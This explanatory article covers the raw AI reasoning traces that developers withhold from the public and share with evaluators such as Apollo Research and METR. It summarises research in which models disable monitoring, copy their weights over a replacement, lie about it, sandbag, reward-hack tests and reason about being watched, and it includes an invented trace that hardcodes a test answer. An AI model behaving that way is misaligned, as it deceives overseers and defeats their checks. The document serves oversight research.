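# Access to raw AI reasoning traces for external evaluators

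## What raw reasoning traces are and who can read them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working text before it gives its answer. The full, unedited working text is called the raw reasoning trace, or raw chain of thought. Most developers of leading models keep it from the public, but several show it to a few chosen external evaluators, which are outside organisations that test the developer's models. These evaluators include METR and Apollo Research, which look for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The trace gives them evidence about why a model acted as it did, beyond what they can infer from its actions and answers.

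The practice of hiding traces goes back to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. In the launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI explained that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to improve the model's reasoning. During training, o1 got better at catching its own mistakes, breaking hard steps into easier ones and dropping approaches that weren't working. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each.

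A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, including what the model has already written. Its written reasoning therefore serves as memory, so a result worked out in line three is available in line thirty. A trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's current developer documentation. After the trace, the model writes its answer, and the developer's software separates the two. Models that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, may also write further reasoning between actions.

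### One task seen three ways

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a function that calculates shipping costs, and gives it three tests the function should pass. The texts below are invented.

| What the reader gets | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | "Weights in the tests are 2, 5 and 12. Formula is right for 2 and 5. For 12 I get 18.40, test wants 17.90. Rounding? No. Bulk discount? Spec doesn't mention one. Folder is called eval_07, so someone is probably grading this. Could just return 17.90 when weight is 12. It's a hack but it passes. Do that, keep the comment neutral." |
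| Reasoning summary | "I compared the formula with the expected values, found a small discrepancy for heavier parcels, and adjusted the function to handle them." |
| Answer alone | "I fixed the shipping function. All three tests now pass." |

A reasoning summary is a shortened rewrite of the raw trace, usually made by another model and shown in its place. The summary in this example contains no false statements, but it would mislead almost anyone. A careful tester could still find the hack by reading the code, but the code doesn't contain the remark about the folder name or the plan to keep the comment neutral. A real summariser might have kept both, but a tester who sees only summaries can't check whether it did.

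The remark about grading is an instance of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers call this awareness verbalised when it appears in the trace. A model that behaves well when it expects to be graded may behave differently when it doesn't, in which case the test result is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A tester who sees only the answer can't tell whether a mistake was deliberate or came from ignorance. Scheming is broader and means covertly pursuing goals that the developer or user did not intend. The neutral comment in the example is a very minor concealment, and a tester worried about scheming would want to know whether the model also conceals things when the stakes are higher.

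All of these are questions about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Testers can often settle a question of ability from outputs, since a model that writes a working exploit has shown it can write one. Propensity depends much more on why the model acted, so the trace is especially useful for judging it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that watching the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from the available evidence, including the trace, and OpenAI has since scored several developers' models on it.

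### Why developers hide the trace

When OpenAI launched o1, it hid the model's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, but explained only the last in detail. OpenAI hoped to read the trace for warning signs, such as the model manipulating its user. This works only if the model can write freely, so the company said it could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. But a trace without such training may contain things OpenAI would not show the public, and it did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". It conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages. In the same post, it published a handful of o1-preview's chains of thought as a showcase.

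Evidence supports the worry about training pressure. In later work on monitoring its own models during training, OpenAI found that the models often stated plans to cheat explicitly, such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag them. When the researchers applied strong supervision directly to the chain of thought, models could learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

The commercial reason has become more explicit since 2024. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a full trace is better training material than an answer alone because it contains the method. OpenAI's documentation now describes "safeguards against distillation" that apply even to encrypted reasoning. Its servers discard earlier reasoning when a customer switches to a different model family or a less capable model, or moves the reasoning to another organisation.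 Anthropic's documentation page for Claude, *Thinking*, gives a vaguer reason, that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". On several recent Claude models, attempts to get the internal reasoning included in the answer may be refused, and the system labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction".

Developers' reasons for withholding raw traces from customers apply less to vetted testers. The user-experience reason does not apply, and neither does the concern about unfiltered content, since a tester looking for misbehaviour wants to see the passages a developer would keep from a customer. The concern about distillation still applies, but less strongly. An evaluator is not usually building a rival model, and a contract can forbid it from passing traces on, but the text could still leak, and a leak becomes more likely as more testers hold copies.

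Giving evaluators access to raw traces could indirectly create training pressure. Reading a trace doesn't change the model, but if an evaluator publishes an embarrassing passage, the developer might respond by training the model not to produce such passages. The developer can address this by committing not to train the model that way, regardless of who reads the traces. OpenAI's 2024 argument supports hiding raw traces from the general public, but it gives little reason to hide them from testers bound by confidentiality. OpenAI wanted to keep the traces honest enough to monitor, which is some reason to let competent people monitor them.

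### What the public can see in late 2026

Developers explain their display policies in the documentation for their APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' programs call a model. Google's *Gemini thinking* covers the Gemini models, Meta's getting-started guide covers Muse Spark, and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* covers xAI's Grok models. The Grok page uses the company name SpaceXSI and was last updated on 23 November 2026.

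Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and run them, and whoever runs one has access to every token it produces. Modular, which makes a system for running models, documents a setting that returns the chain-of-thought text separately from the answer. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* noted that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gives full access to its reasoning, while the company's hosted models do not.

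| Developer and models | Raw trace | Summary | What else the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, up to GPT-6.2 | No | On request; may require the customer to verify its organisation | Encrypted reasoning; a count of reasoning tokens |
| Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5.2 | No, under any display setting | On request for newer models; by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Encrypted copy of the full reasoning |
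| Google, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | On request | Encrypted reasoning; a count of thought tokens |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | The guide offers no setting for it | On request | Encrypted reasoning, on request |
| xAI / SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | No | Yes | Encrypted reasoning; a count of reasoning tokens |
| Makers of open-weight models, such as gpt-oss | Yes | Not needed | The model itself |

The Meta row is the least certain. The guide has settings for a summary and for encrypted reasoning, which is typical of developers that withhold the raw text, but it does not explicitly state that Meta withholds it. The guide also describes Muse Spark 1.1, while Meta's developer site now lists version 1.3.

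Researchers without special access can read less of some leading models' reasoning now than they could in spring 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking to any customer, but the company moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to its 2025 documentation. xAI made a similar change. Box, a cloud-storage company that offered Grok 3 Mini to its own customers, listed the model's raw thinking traces as accessible when it described the April 2025 release.

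A model working through a long task needs its earlier reasoning to continue, so developers send the customer an encrypted copy, which the customer's program returns unchanged with the next request. An outside tester who runs a hundred sessions on a Claude model therefore has a hundred complete traces on disk but can't read any of them. The tester can tell from the bill how much is missing, because Anthropic charges for every token of the original reasoning but returns only a summary or, by default on its newer models, no readable text.

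### How a tester gets the raw text

Privileged trace access is permission for a chosen outside party to read raw traces that ordinary users cannot see. Granting it takes little engineering. The developer's servers already hold the raw text, since they need it to make the summary and the encrypted copy, so they mostly just have to return it to one more party. The developer can mark a tester's account so that the ordinary interface includes the raw trace, or set up a separate endpoint (a web address to which the tester's programs send requests) that returns raw text instead of a summary. OpenAI's response format already has a field for raw traces, the "reasoning_text" that puzzled the users in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, which gpt-oss fills and the hosted models leave unused.

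Public documentation rarely mentions such arrangements. Anthropic came closest in 2025, when it told customers who needed the full thinking of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. Evaluators could in principle use this commercial route, but it was not designed for them. Evaluators' own reports give more detail about who received what, as do the system cards that developers publish with their models to describe tests and safeguards.

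The form of access affects what a tester can learn. With a live endpoint, the tester can run its own tasks, find a suspicious passage, change one detail of the task and see whether the passage comes back. If the developer provides a folder of transcripts, the tester can read them but cannot run follow-up tests, and has to trust that the developer selected them fairly. The developer can also offer to search the traces itself and report what it finds, but the tester then has to rely on the organisation it was supposed to check.

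### What a trace is evidence of

Traces do not always reflect the process that produced the answer, which weakens the case for seeking access to them. The degree to which they do is called faithfulness. Anthropic tested it for the system cards of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Its researchers took multiple-choice questions that the model got wrong and added a clue that gave the answer away, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If the model then switched to A, it had presumably used the clue, but the trace often did not mention it.

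In August 2025 METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argued that this sets the wrong standard. METR proposed treating the trace less as the model's account of its reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. Someone adding two and three doesn't need paper, so a blank sheet doesn't show whether they did the sum, but someone multiplying two six-digit numbers will probably write down some steps. Much of what evaluators fear, such as planning covert sabotage, seems closer to the multiplication, in that a model would probably have to work through some of it in the trace.

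To test the idea, METR made the clues harder. It wrote 131 of them, some trivial and others that took work to solve, such as a record of a software change in which the expected answer appeared as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult maths problems that had whole-number answers, so that a model could not succeed by guessing. It then measured how confident each model was in a clue's solution when the model had to respond without writing anything first. If confidence was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as one that required the trace. METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model from China.

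METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning. It found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and it suspected that even those three might be mislabeled. This result measures faithfulness in a relaxed sense. The strict test is whether a model admits to using a clue, and the models did not do so reliably, even when the clues were complex. METR illustrates the difference with a made-up trace whose writer claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. The dream is false, but the arithmetic still reveals the clue.

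METR also tested whether a reader who did not know about the clue could detect its use. It gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problem, the trace and the answer, but not the original prompt. o3 detected clue use in 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and in about 99% even where the clue was trivial and the trace often unfaithful. It correctly judged that no clue had been used in 96.2% of the runs in which the model had solved the problem without one.

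That second figure matters when misbehavior is rare. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, a detector this good would almost certainly catch that run, but it would also flag about 38 runs in which the model did nothing wrong. Somebody then has to read all 39 traces to find the real case, which a tester without the raw text cannot do.

The result has limits. The test used clues as a stand-in for harmful reasoning, and METR had to write what it called a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all. A model trying to hide its reasoning might write differently. METR partly addressed this by running a contest with the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to prompt models into disguising their reasoning, and it judged its results robust to modest pressure of this kind. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and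 that's good* reports a similar finding. Both findings describe particular models at a particular time. METR's argument also depends on the task being too hard for the model to do without writing, and fewer tasks will be that hard as models improve.

So a trace is much better evidence that something happened than that it did not. A written plan to cheat, followed by the cheating, is strong evidence. A clean trace is weaker evidence of good conduct, because the model may not write down a short piece of reasoning, or the developer may have trained it to produce clean-looking traces, which a reader cannot detect from the text alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint position paper by researchers from several developers and outside institutes, accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Evaluators also need to check a stated motive against behaviour, as the dream example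 shows.

Evaluation awareness is the hardest thing to detect from reasoning traces. Working out a sabotage plan takes many steps, but a model may recognise a test from a folder name alone, without any reasoning steps. If a trace contains the words "someone is probably grading this", the tester knows the model suspected a test, but if it contains nothing like that, the model may have missed the signs or may have noticed them without writing it down.

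## Apollo Research and OpenAI: from o1 without traces to o3 with them

Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's models since 2024, at first without their raw reasoning traces and later with them. No other case comes closer to a before-and-after comparison of what traces add, but other things also changed between the two studies. The models were different, Apollo wrote new tests, and by 2025 Apollo was OpenAI's research partner as well as an outside evaluator.

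### Testing o1 without its reasoning

Apollo tested successive versions of o1 in the weeks before its release in December 2024 to find out whether the model could scheme when scheming was a good way to reach a goal it had been given. Apollo Research's *Demo Example* (2025) describes one scenario. o1 plays a research assistant at an AI company, with instructions to maximise long-term research speed at all costs. A user asks it to read a file and choose between two projects, one on AI safety and one that would speed up AI capabilities. The file also contains an internal email in which engineers plan to replace the assistant with a new AI that puts safety research first. A second file describes how the company monitors the assistant and includes a rule against changing the monitoring settings without the security team's approval.

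The task only required o1 to pick a project. In some runs, it first switched off the monitoring and copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) over those of its replacement. When a user later asked about these actions, o1 usually denied taking them.

o1 completed the whole sequence in less than 1% of cases. Single acts of scheming were more common, at roughly 1% to 10% in most of the conditions Apollo tried, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode recorded just after the release. The lying was much more consistent. When o1 had done something wrong and Apollo asked about it, the model kept up the deception in over 85% of cases, as Apollo's Alexander Meinke reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2025), a talk on the December 2024 study of the same name. Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus usually admitted what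 they had done.

Apollo could establish all of this without reasoning traces, because a log shows that the model changed the settings and a transcript shows its denial. Apollo could also rule out one explanation of o1's behaviour by experiment. OpenAI trains its models to rank a software developer's instructions above a user's, so o1 might have schemed only because its goal came from the developer. Apollo moved the goal into a user message and got almost the same results.

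Showing that o1 had acted on purpose was harder, because a model can also change a settings file after misreading the documentation. When Apollo tested o1-preview a few months earlier, the model sometimes revealed its reasoning in its answers. Meinke said on the podcast that OpenAI had almost entirely trained this out of the full o1.

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured commands such as an instruction to open a file. As a workaround, Apollo added a field to every tool call and labelled it as the model's internal working memory, so that o1 would treat it as a private scratchpad. o1 filled in the field after finishing its hidden reasoning, so the entry was at best a summary written afterwards, usually a single short phrase. In the runs where o1 schemed, the phrase was often something like "we must sabotage", although no prompt had mentioned sabotage. Meinke concluded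 that o1 had not stumbled into the behaviour, which seems right.

The scratchpad had obvious weaknesses. Sometimes o1 wrote only the word "reasons" in it. In one run it wrote that it would probably be best to stop putting its thoughts there. Meinke suspected that the model was sometimes holding back, but he couldn't check this against the hidden trace. Apollo also warns in its write-up that the summaries may not represent the true reasoning. As with a full trace, an incriminating scratchpad entry is much better evidence than a harmless one.

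The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether Apollo could learn about hidden reasoning from Chinese models that displayed theirs. Meinke replied that nobody could download those models yet, and that Apollo avoided sending its tests to companies that had not assured it they would keep the tests out of training data.

### Reading the motives of the other models

Apollo tested six models in the December 2024 study. *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*, a news summary of the study, lists them as o1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. Only o1 had a separate, hidden trace. The other five were an older type of model, and any reasoning they wrote appeared in their ordinary output, where Apollo could read it.

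Apollo could read a good deal of Claude 3 Opus's reasoning. Meinke described the model going back and forth over an ethical dilemma before concluding that its goal, such as efficient public transport, was too important to give up. When Apollo questioned it afterwards, it wrote that it should be evasive without directly lying, but then it lied directly. o1's scratchpad showed no such struggle, and sabotage was often the first thing it mentioned.

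o1 wrote its short phrase after an unknown amount of hidden reasoning, which might have contained the same dilemma, so the phrase doesn't show that o1 had fewer scruples. Apollo could say that Opus had weighed the ethics, with the usual caution about whether written reasoning is faithful, but it could say only that o1 had probably acted deliberately.

The study also tested for sandbagging. The models learned from files in the test environment that if they did too well at maths, their developers would remove the ability. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told 80,000 Hours that models would write that they knew all ten answers, then plan to get six wrong so that the result looked realistic. A tester without access to the reasoning can still detect sandbagging by giving the same questions with and without the threat and comparing average scores, but can't tell which answers the model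 got wrong on purpose.

### Testing o3 with its traces

After the o1 results, OpenAI approached Apollo about how to reduce scheming, and the two published a joint study in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), Apollo had access to the raw traces of o3 and o4-mini throughout the project, with a limit on how fast it could make requests. OpenAI did most of the training and supplied the infrastructure, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis.

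Hobbhahn said in The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Can We Stop AI Deception?* that the project would have been impossible without the traces. He credited people at OpenAI who "fought long and hard" for the access, which suggests that it was exceptional. He didn't think anyone outside the company had studied this reasoning in so much detail before.

The study measured covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information that matters to the task, as a proxy for scheming. One evaluation tests whether the model skips items on a very long checklist and claims to have finished. Another tests whether it falsifies a log when it has to record readings that exceed a permitted limit. A third gives it an impossible programming task. When asked to compress a file further than was possible, one model claimed success and described at length a quantum compression algorithm it had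 made up.

To reduce this behaviour, the researchers used deliberative alignment, an OpenAI training technique. They wrote about a page of principles against deception, gave the model tasks along with the principles, and kept the runs in which it followed them for the right reasons. They trained the model on those runs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes. Selecting the runs already required traces, since an honest final answer doesn't show why the model was honest.

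The training covered one kind of misbehaviour, secretly breaking a rule. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations covering other kinds, with more than 180 environments in all. They fixed the principles about a month into the project and never revised them in response to test results, to avoid tailoring the training to the tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the rates of misbehaviour before and after training.

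| Model | Covert actions before training | After | Mentions of being tested before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but on a separate OpenAI test built from conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests use different methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI said it did not fully understand the gap between the results.

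### Which findings depended on the traces

The finding that covert actions fell depended least on the traces. According to Hobbhahn, the output almost always showed that a covert action had taken place, often with a sign of concealment such as a hidden file. Apollo used the traces to rule out confusion. Its staff spent days reading thousands of runs themselves, rather than delegating the work to a language model, and marked as "confirmed hits" only those in which the model had clearly reasoned its way to the deception. A tester without traces could probably have found a large drop too, but would have had weaker evidence against the objection that the models had simply become less confused.

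The figures for evaluation awareness came entirely from the traces, and they raise the possibility that the training had partly taught the models to recognise tests and behave well in them. To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning, which required more access than transcripts alone. When they removed mentions of being tested and had the model continue until no mention remained, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such mentions into traces that had none, the rate fell from 24% to 18%.

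The table gives a rough upper limit on how much of the improvement this could explain. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of samples. Even if all of those samples would otherwise have contained a covert action, awareness of being tested would explain only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which the rate of covert actions fell. For o4-mini the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points, about two-thirds. Hobbhahn thought that awareness explained part of the result but not most of it, and the figures support him better for o3 than for o4-mini. These limits count only awareness that the models put into words.

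Apollo asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging and told it that the model would not be deployed if anyone discovered the sandbagging. Apollo found that o3 sometimes answered honestly only because it had worked out that the situation was a test. If Apollo had seen only the outputs, it would have had to count those honest answers as a sign of good character. In rare cases, o3 believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning and deliberately gave the false answer.

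The traces were also useful for studying the failures that remained after training. In some, o3 or o4-mini took a covert action without considering the principles. In others, the model discussed the principles and broke them anyway, and in a very few it made up new ones. These failures might need different remedies, although they can look the same without the traces.

Apollo still found the traces hard to read. Some ran to several pages and kept returning to options the model had already rejected, so no single passage explained the final action. The wording could also be very odd. Hobbhahn read out one trace that included the sentence "Now we send email, but we might still disclaim illusions", and he could not say whether it described scheming. He said the excerpts in the paper were chosen because they were clear, and he advised reading traces with heavy scepticism while assuming they are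 probably right about the general direction.

### What the study could say about Gemini, Claude and Grok

Apollo also found covert behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. But the special access covered only OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and neither OpenAI's nor Apollo's account of the study mentions raw traces for any other developer's model.

This limited the comparison. Apollo had designed its tests so that outputs would normally reveal a covert action, so it could still report that the other models had lied or sabotaged work. But the published figures for evaluation awareness and the experiment with edited reasoning cover only OpenAI's models. They don't show whether o3 recognised tests more often than Gemini did, or whether Claude's covert actions were as deliberate as o3's.

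The more open developer also risks embarrassment, because outsiders can quote its traces as evidence against its model. Hobbhahn worried that people would read the excerpts as proof that OpenAI's models were unusually bad. He compared the case to Anthropic's study of blackmail by AI models, which drew a public backlash against Anthropic even though other companies' models behaved the same way. He thought the ugly traces resulted partly from OpenAI's sensible decision not to train the reasoning to look good.

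### Metagaming

OpenAI kept giving Apollo traces after the joint study, including on two of the three days Apollo spent testing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, according to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*. In March 2026, Apollo's Bronson Schoen and OpenAI's Jenny Nitishinskaya published the most distinctive research to come from this access.

It grew out of a puzzle Schoen had found while reading traces. He said on The Cognitive Revolution episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that a version of the model from partway through training would correctly identify an alignment test, reason about it for pages, and then choose the bad answer because it had decided this was what the testers wanted. The term "evaluation awareness" didn't describe this well, because people usually assume a model will behave better when it spots a test.

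*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) proposed a broader term, "metagaming", for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it was given. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the story to decide what a character does. A model might consider whether hidden tests will run on its code, or whether anyone can see that it used a forbidden tool. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong or doesn't distinguish between being tested and being trained.

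To trace where the habit came from, they compared checkpoints, or copies of o3 saved at successive points in its training. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's abilities and preceded any safety training. Over this stretch, the share of samples on alignment evaluations that explicitly mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Such mentions stayed at zero on tests of ability, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

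In one scenario, a tester who saw only the model's behaviour would have missed a change in its reasoning. The model privately fills in a survey that will decide what powers it gets in a later deployment. It then has to send a copy to a safety review board, which will refuse the upgrade if the answers seem too power-seeking. During training, the model's rate of misbehaviour went up and down but ended close to where it started, while its reasoning increasingly concerned oversight and what might earn a reward.

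Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked some simpler explanations for the rise in metagaming. In the log-falsification test, metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the models weren't just writing more. Incentives did matter. In a question-and-answer test, awareness of the evaluation rose sharply over training when a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when a low score would.

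They also compared the last of these checkpoints with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training. In the log-falsification test, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. In the question-and-answer test, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%. The model may have improved on the first test because it learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing its metagaming down. The researchers could not yet tell which, even with full access to the traces.

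Some findings depended on the exact wording of the traces. During training, o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be observing or grading it, which the researchers noticed only by reading a great many traces by hand. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. METR had seen GPT-5 attribute its tests to Redwood Research and took this for a mistake about who was running them, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not have meant the organisation. A reasoning summary would probably have replaced such terms with ordinary English, hiding the pattern.

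OpenAI could also look for metagaming in real use, which outsiders can't do without its data. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent traffic from OpenAI staff using Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. The two rates come from different models and aren't comparable, but both are far below the rates in the tests.

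Even this access left the models' motives partly unclear. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that a reader can't directly extract the reason for a misaligned action from the trace. Schoen has since called monitoring of the chain of thought "necessary but not sufficient". He also argued on the podcast that garbled reasoning is a better sign than polished reasoning, because polish may mean that training has taught the model to make its thinking look acceptable. Other researchers can't easily test these conclusions because they would need the raw traces of o3 checkpoints that OpenAI never offered to the public.

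## METR's tests of OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

While Apollo looks for scheming, METR mostly measures how much a model can do without human help, to learn whether it could automate AI research or keep itself running outside its developer's control. A score can understate a model's abilities if the model wasn't trying, or overstate them if it cheated, so METR has used OpenAI's raw traces largely to check for these two problems.

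METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

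### From 25 traces to more than a thousand

When METR tested o3 before its release in April 2025, it had little time and could not read the model's reasoning. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR saying that it had tried only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools).

METR could still detect cheating from the outputs alone. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, and in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. In one case, METR asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip. o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step that the timer relied on. To find such cases, METR inspected suspiciously high scores, had Claude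 3.7 Sonnet search the outputs, and checked the flagged runs by hand.

METR then found a way to get evidence from traces it couldn't read. It gave OpenAI a classifier, which was a language model prompted to estimate how likely it was that o3 had cheated, given a trace and an answer. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back the 15 highest-scoring results and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR's staff confirmed that the flagged traces contained reasoning about cheating, but they learned little else about those runs because o3 had described much the same strategy in its output. Ten random traces were also too few to show how often the classifier missed cheating. Even if one in ten of the unflagged queries had involved cheating, a random sample of ten would contain none about a third of the time.

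With GPT-5, OpenAI began letting METR read raw traces itself.

| Subject | Raw reasoning METR could read | What else OpenAI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | None during the evaluation; 25 results in a pilot METR described in June | Results from METR's classifier |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Traces in some assessments; a monitor checked 789 runs | Background information and answers to a checklist |
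| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Traces from a separate endpoint; METR examined 81 transcripts | Checklist answers, some of them confidential |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Traces through the API | A "railfree" version of the model, updated questionnaire answers, reports of internal incidents |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts with raw traces | Six days on OpenAI's premises, answers from staff |

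The last row lists an investigation, not a test of a new model. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes that behavior.

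METR did not always have time to use the access it was given. It first received GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and an endpoint with visible reasoning traces a day later. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI declared it final on the 11th. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th.

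The trace endpoint also lacked zero data retention, so OpenAI could keep copies of what METR sent. This is a drawback for an evaluator that wants to keep its tasks out of training data. It may be one reason METR read traces from only 81 runs, although METR said it hoped to analyse traces across all its main tests in future.

### What GPT-5's traces added

METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks and estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. It concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers ten times faster, sabotage AI development or survive as a rogue copy. Both the estimate and the conclusion assumed that GPT-5 had tried to do well on the tests.

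METR used a monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini to check 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). If the runs were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the true rate of sandbagging planned in writing would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. The monitor can't have been perfect, but the sample was large enough to make frequent sandbagging of this kind unlikely. Only frequent sandbagging, or sandbagging concentrated on the hardest tasks, would have distorted the time-horizon estimate much.

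In addition to the traces, METR considered GPT-5's failures. It identified at least seven tasks at which the model never succeeded and judged that these failures reflected real limits. METR also admitted that it had taken no rigorous countermeasures, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests. It argued that faking the results without detection would have required an unlikely jump in the model's capabilities or in its ability to keep its plans out of the trace.

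The traces also helped METR find cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases. It sometimes takes expert knowledge to distinguish a clever shortcut from an exploit by looking only at the code, and intent is even harder to judge. On one programming task, models often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as cheating but acknowledged that the label was debatable. A trace can show whether the model thought it was stealing the answers or using material it was allowed to use.

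METR found evaluation awareness in GPT-5 by reading its traces manually. The model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. It correctly recognised a "well-known Metr 'Fix Embedding' challenge" in one run, but named the wrong test or organisation in others.

This finding somewhat weakens the sandbagging result. METR saw no written plan to underperform, but it did see GPT-5 name the test and the tester in writing, and a model that can do that has much of what it needs to decide when to underperform.

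### The assurance checklist

The clean traces would have meant little if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning. METR therefore listed assumptions that its conclusions depended on and asked OpenAI for information about each. The system card summarises some of the answers.

| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI told METR | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
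| Training had not taught GPT-5 to mislead its testers | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, or put direct training pressure on the trace to hide misaligned reasoning | Clean traces and low scores could both be products of training |
| GPT-5 was not far better than earlier models at sandbagging or sabotage | METR's results fitted the growth in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the traces were harder to monitor than METR assumed | GPT-5 might hide plans that earlier models would have written down |
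| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | METR might have tested the model well below its real strength |

METR said this background information gave it much higher confidence than in earlier pre-release evaluations. The answers are carefully limited, though. Ruling out "direct" training pressure does not rule out indirect pressure, for example if training a model to give honest-looking answers also changes how it reasons. For several of the other assurances, OpenAI stated only that it was not aware of a problem.

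For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR added questions about how OpenAI used the model. OpenAI replied that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR said it had not independently verified any of the assurances and was assuming they were true. METR therefore trusted the score partly because of clean-looking traces, which it trusted partly because OpenAI said it had not trained them to look that way.

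OpenAI's checklist answers are still better than none. METR can compare a specific written statement with later evidence, and an employee who knows the statement is false can object to a definite claim. But OpenAI is still vouching for the evidence that METR uses to check it.

### What 81 transcripts could show

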